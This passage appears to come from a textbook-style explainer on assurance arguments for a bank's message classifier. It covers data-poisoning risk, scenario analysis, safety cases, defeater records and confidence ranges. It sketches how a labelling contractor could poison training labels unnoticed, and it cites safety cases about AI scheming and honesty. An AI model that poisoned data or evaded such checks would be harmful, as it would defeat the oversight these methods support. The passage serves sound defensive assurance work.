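Barrett and colleagues point out that shared staff and budgets can also connect controls that look separate. If the same two people review the code, check the labels and investigate alerts, one busy month weakens all three.

Some common causes are accidents. For example, a faulty update to the bank's labelling software could corrupt every partition at once. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two accidents of this kind. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a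 single change passed through ordinary controls, with no attacker involved.

### Working through scenarios

Scenario analysis follows one possible failure from its cause to the harm. Unlike a sum of probabilities, it can show how controls depend on one another and who would notice a problem.

Suppose an employee of the bank's labelling contractor changes the instructions for annotators, so that messages about delivery fees count as card problems. The annotators follow the new instructions honestly and label the same messages the same way, so a check on their agreement finds nothing wrong. The next model sends reports of the delivery scam to the card team. Overall accuracy hardly changes because these reports are rare, and the bank finds out six weeks later when customers complain.

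Given this scenario, the bank could require its fraud team to approve any change to the instructions and could monitor the delivery scam separately. Lowering the 2% in the table would not have suggested either control.

The external review of DeepMind's safety case used a similar method. Six people spent about four person-months on the review. They wrote their own accounts of how an AI system could cause severe harm, then compared these accounts with DeepMind's argument. They separated events that do harm directly from earlier events that weaken the defences. A bank that lists only direct attacks on its classifier could miss the second kind, such as a decision to stop checking labels to save money.

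However, scenarios do not show how likely the harm is, and people tend to write down the ones that come easily to mind. The bank can use scenarios to find missing premises and the sum to decide which of those premises matter most.

### Assurance arguments and their critics

A structured assurance argument, such as a safety case, breaks a broad claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The bank might claim that poisoning is unlikely to send fraud reports to the wrong team. One branch of the argument would contain the certificate and the evidence for each of its premises. Other branches would cover uncertified messages, detection and recovery.

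Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how AI researchers have adopted safety cases for the most capable models. They argue that this work focuses on the decision to release a finished model and treats the model as safe because tests found no problem. In aviation, by contrast, an engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the evidence. They acknowledge that some of the AI work discusses earlier stages, but in little detail. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case serves only to approve a decision already made.

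This criticism applies to a poisoning certificate. The bank computes the radius at the end of training, but most of the evidence for the certificate's premises comes from earlier decisions about who can contribute data, who writes the labelling instructions and who can edit the code. If the bank starts its argument only when the model is ready, it may find that nobody kept that evidence.

Feakins and colleagues recommend established tools from safety engineering, including a hazard log and a named owner for each risk, as well as the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the owner can stop reducing a risk only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so meeting the 5% limit would not be enough. If staff can read 200 uncertified fraud reports for £4 each, the bank would spend £800 to avoid an expected loss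 of up to £135,000, which would hardly be disproportionate.

#### Recording doubts

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of possible unexpected turbulence higher up, which casts doubt on the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording defeaters. The criteria include who raised the doubt, why it matters, which part of the system it affects, what would reopen it and what risk remains after the response.

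A card for the bank might say that labels are reliable unless someone changes the annotators' instructions. A member of the fraud team raised this doubt while working through the scenario above. Such a change affects every partition, so the certificate does not help. In response, the fraud team must approve each change, and the bank will reopen the card if it hires a new contractor. The remaining risk is that the fraud team approves a harmful change by mistake. Gohar and colleagues have tried their cards on two systems but not yet in a user study, so it is unclear how much the cards improve decisions.

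Some practitioners count the doubts they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means nine of ten doubts have been resolved. The count is not a probability, and the one remaining doubt could be the most serious. It is a reasonable way to track progress but would be a poor basis for approving the classifier.

Other methods calculate confidence throughout an argument, with varying assumptions about how its parts are related. Diemert and Weber (2026) note in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that the extra effort has discouraged practitioners from using such methods. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts as the main method for a whole safety case, because small doubts accumulate until confidence in the top claim is very low, but they still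 consider it useful for finding weak points. The sum of doubts suits the bank's narrower calculation, which has only a few premises, all of which must hold.

### When to withhold the number

A single figure is reasonable when the bank has records of enough comparable events. It may have these for stolen passwords, because it has thousands of customers and investigates thefts every month, but it has no comparable record for the training code or the pretrained model.

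When the evidence supports only a rough judgement, the bank should report a range. Adding up the lowest figures in the sensitivity table gives a bound of 0.9%, and adding up the highest gives 13%, with labelling and the pretrained model accounting for most of the difference. This range is less convenient than a single figure of 4%, but it shows the head of fraud operations that the evidence does not settle whether the classifier meets the 5% limit. The head could then approve a limited trial in which staff read every fraud report, or wait for better evidence.

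Sometimes even a range would be misleading. If the publisher of the pretrained model discloses nothing about its data or security, the bank may have no basis for setting the top of the range at 5% rather than 50%. It can then leave that premise out of the sum and claim only that poisoning has at most a 3% chance of changing the certified answer by any other route. The report to the owner should state just as prominently that the bank makes no claim about the pretrained model.

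Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) show similar restraint in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They outline an argument that a particular training method would make an AI system honest enough for limited use, and they list the assumptions the argument needs. They say they do not think a strong argument of this kind is currently possible, but the outline is still useful because it identifies the missing evidence.

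Barrett and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a hazard is so new that nobody can say how likely or how severe it is. They suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. For the bank, that could mean letting customers report fraud by telephone and keeping enough trained staff to sort messages by hand in case it has to switch off the classifier.
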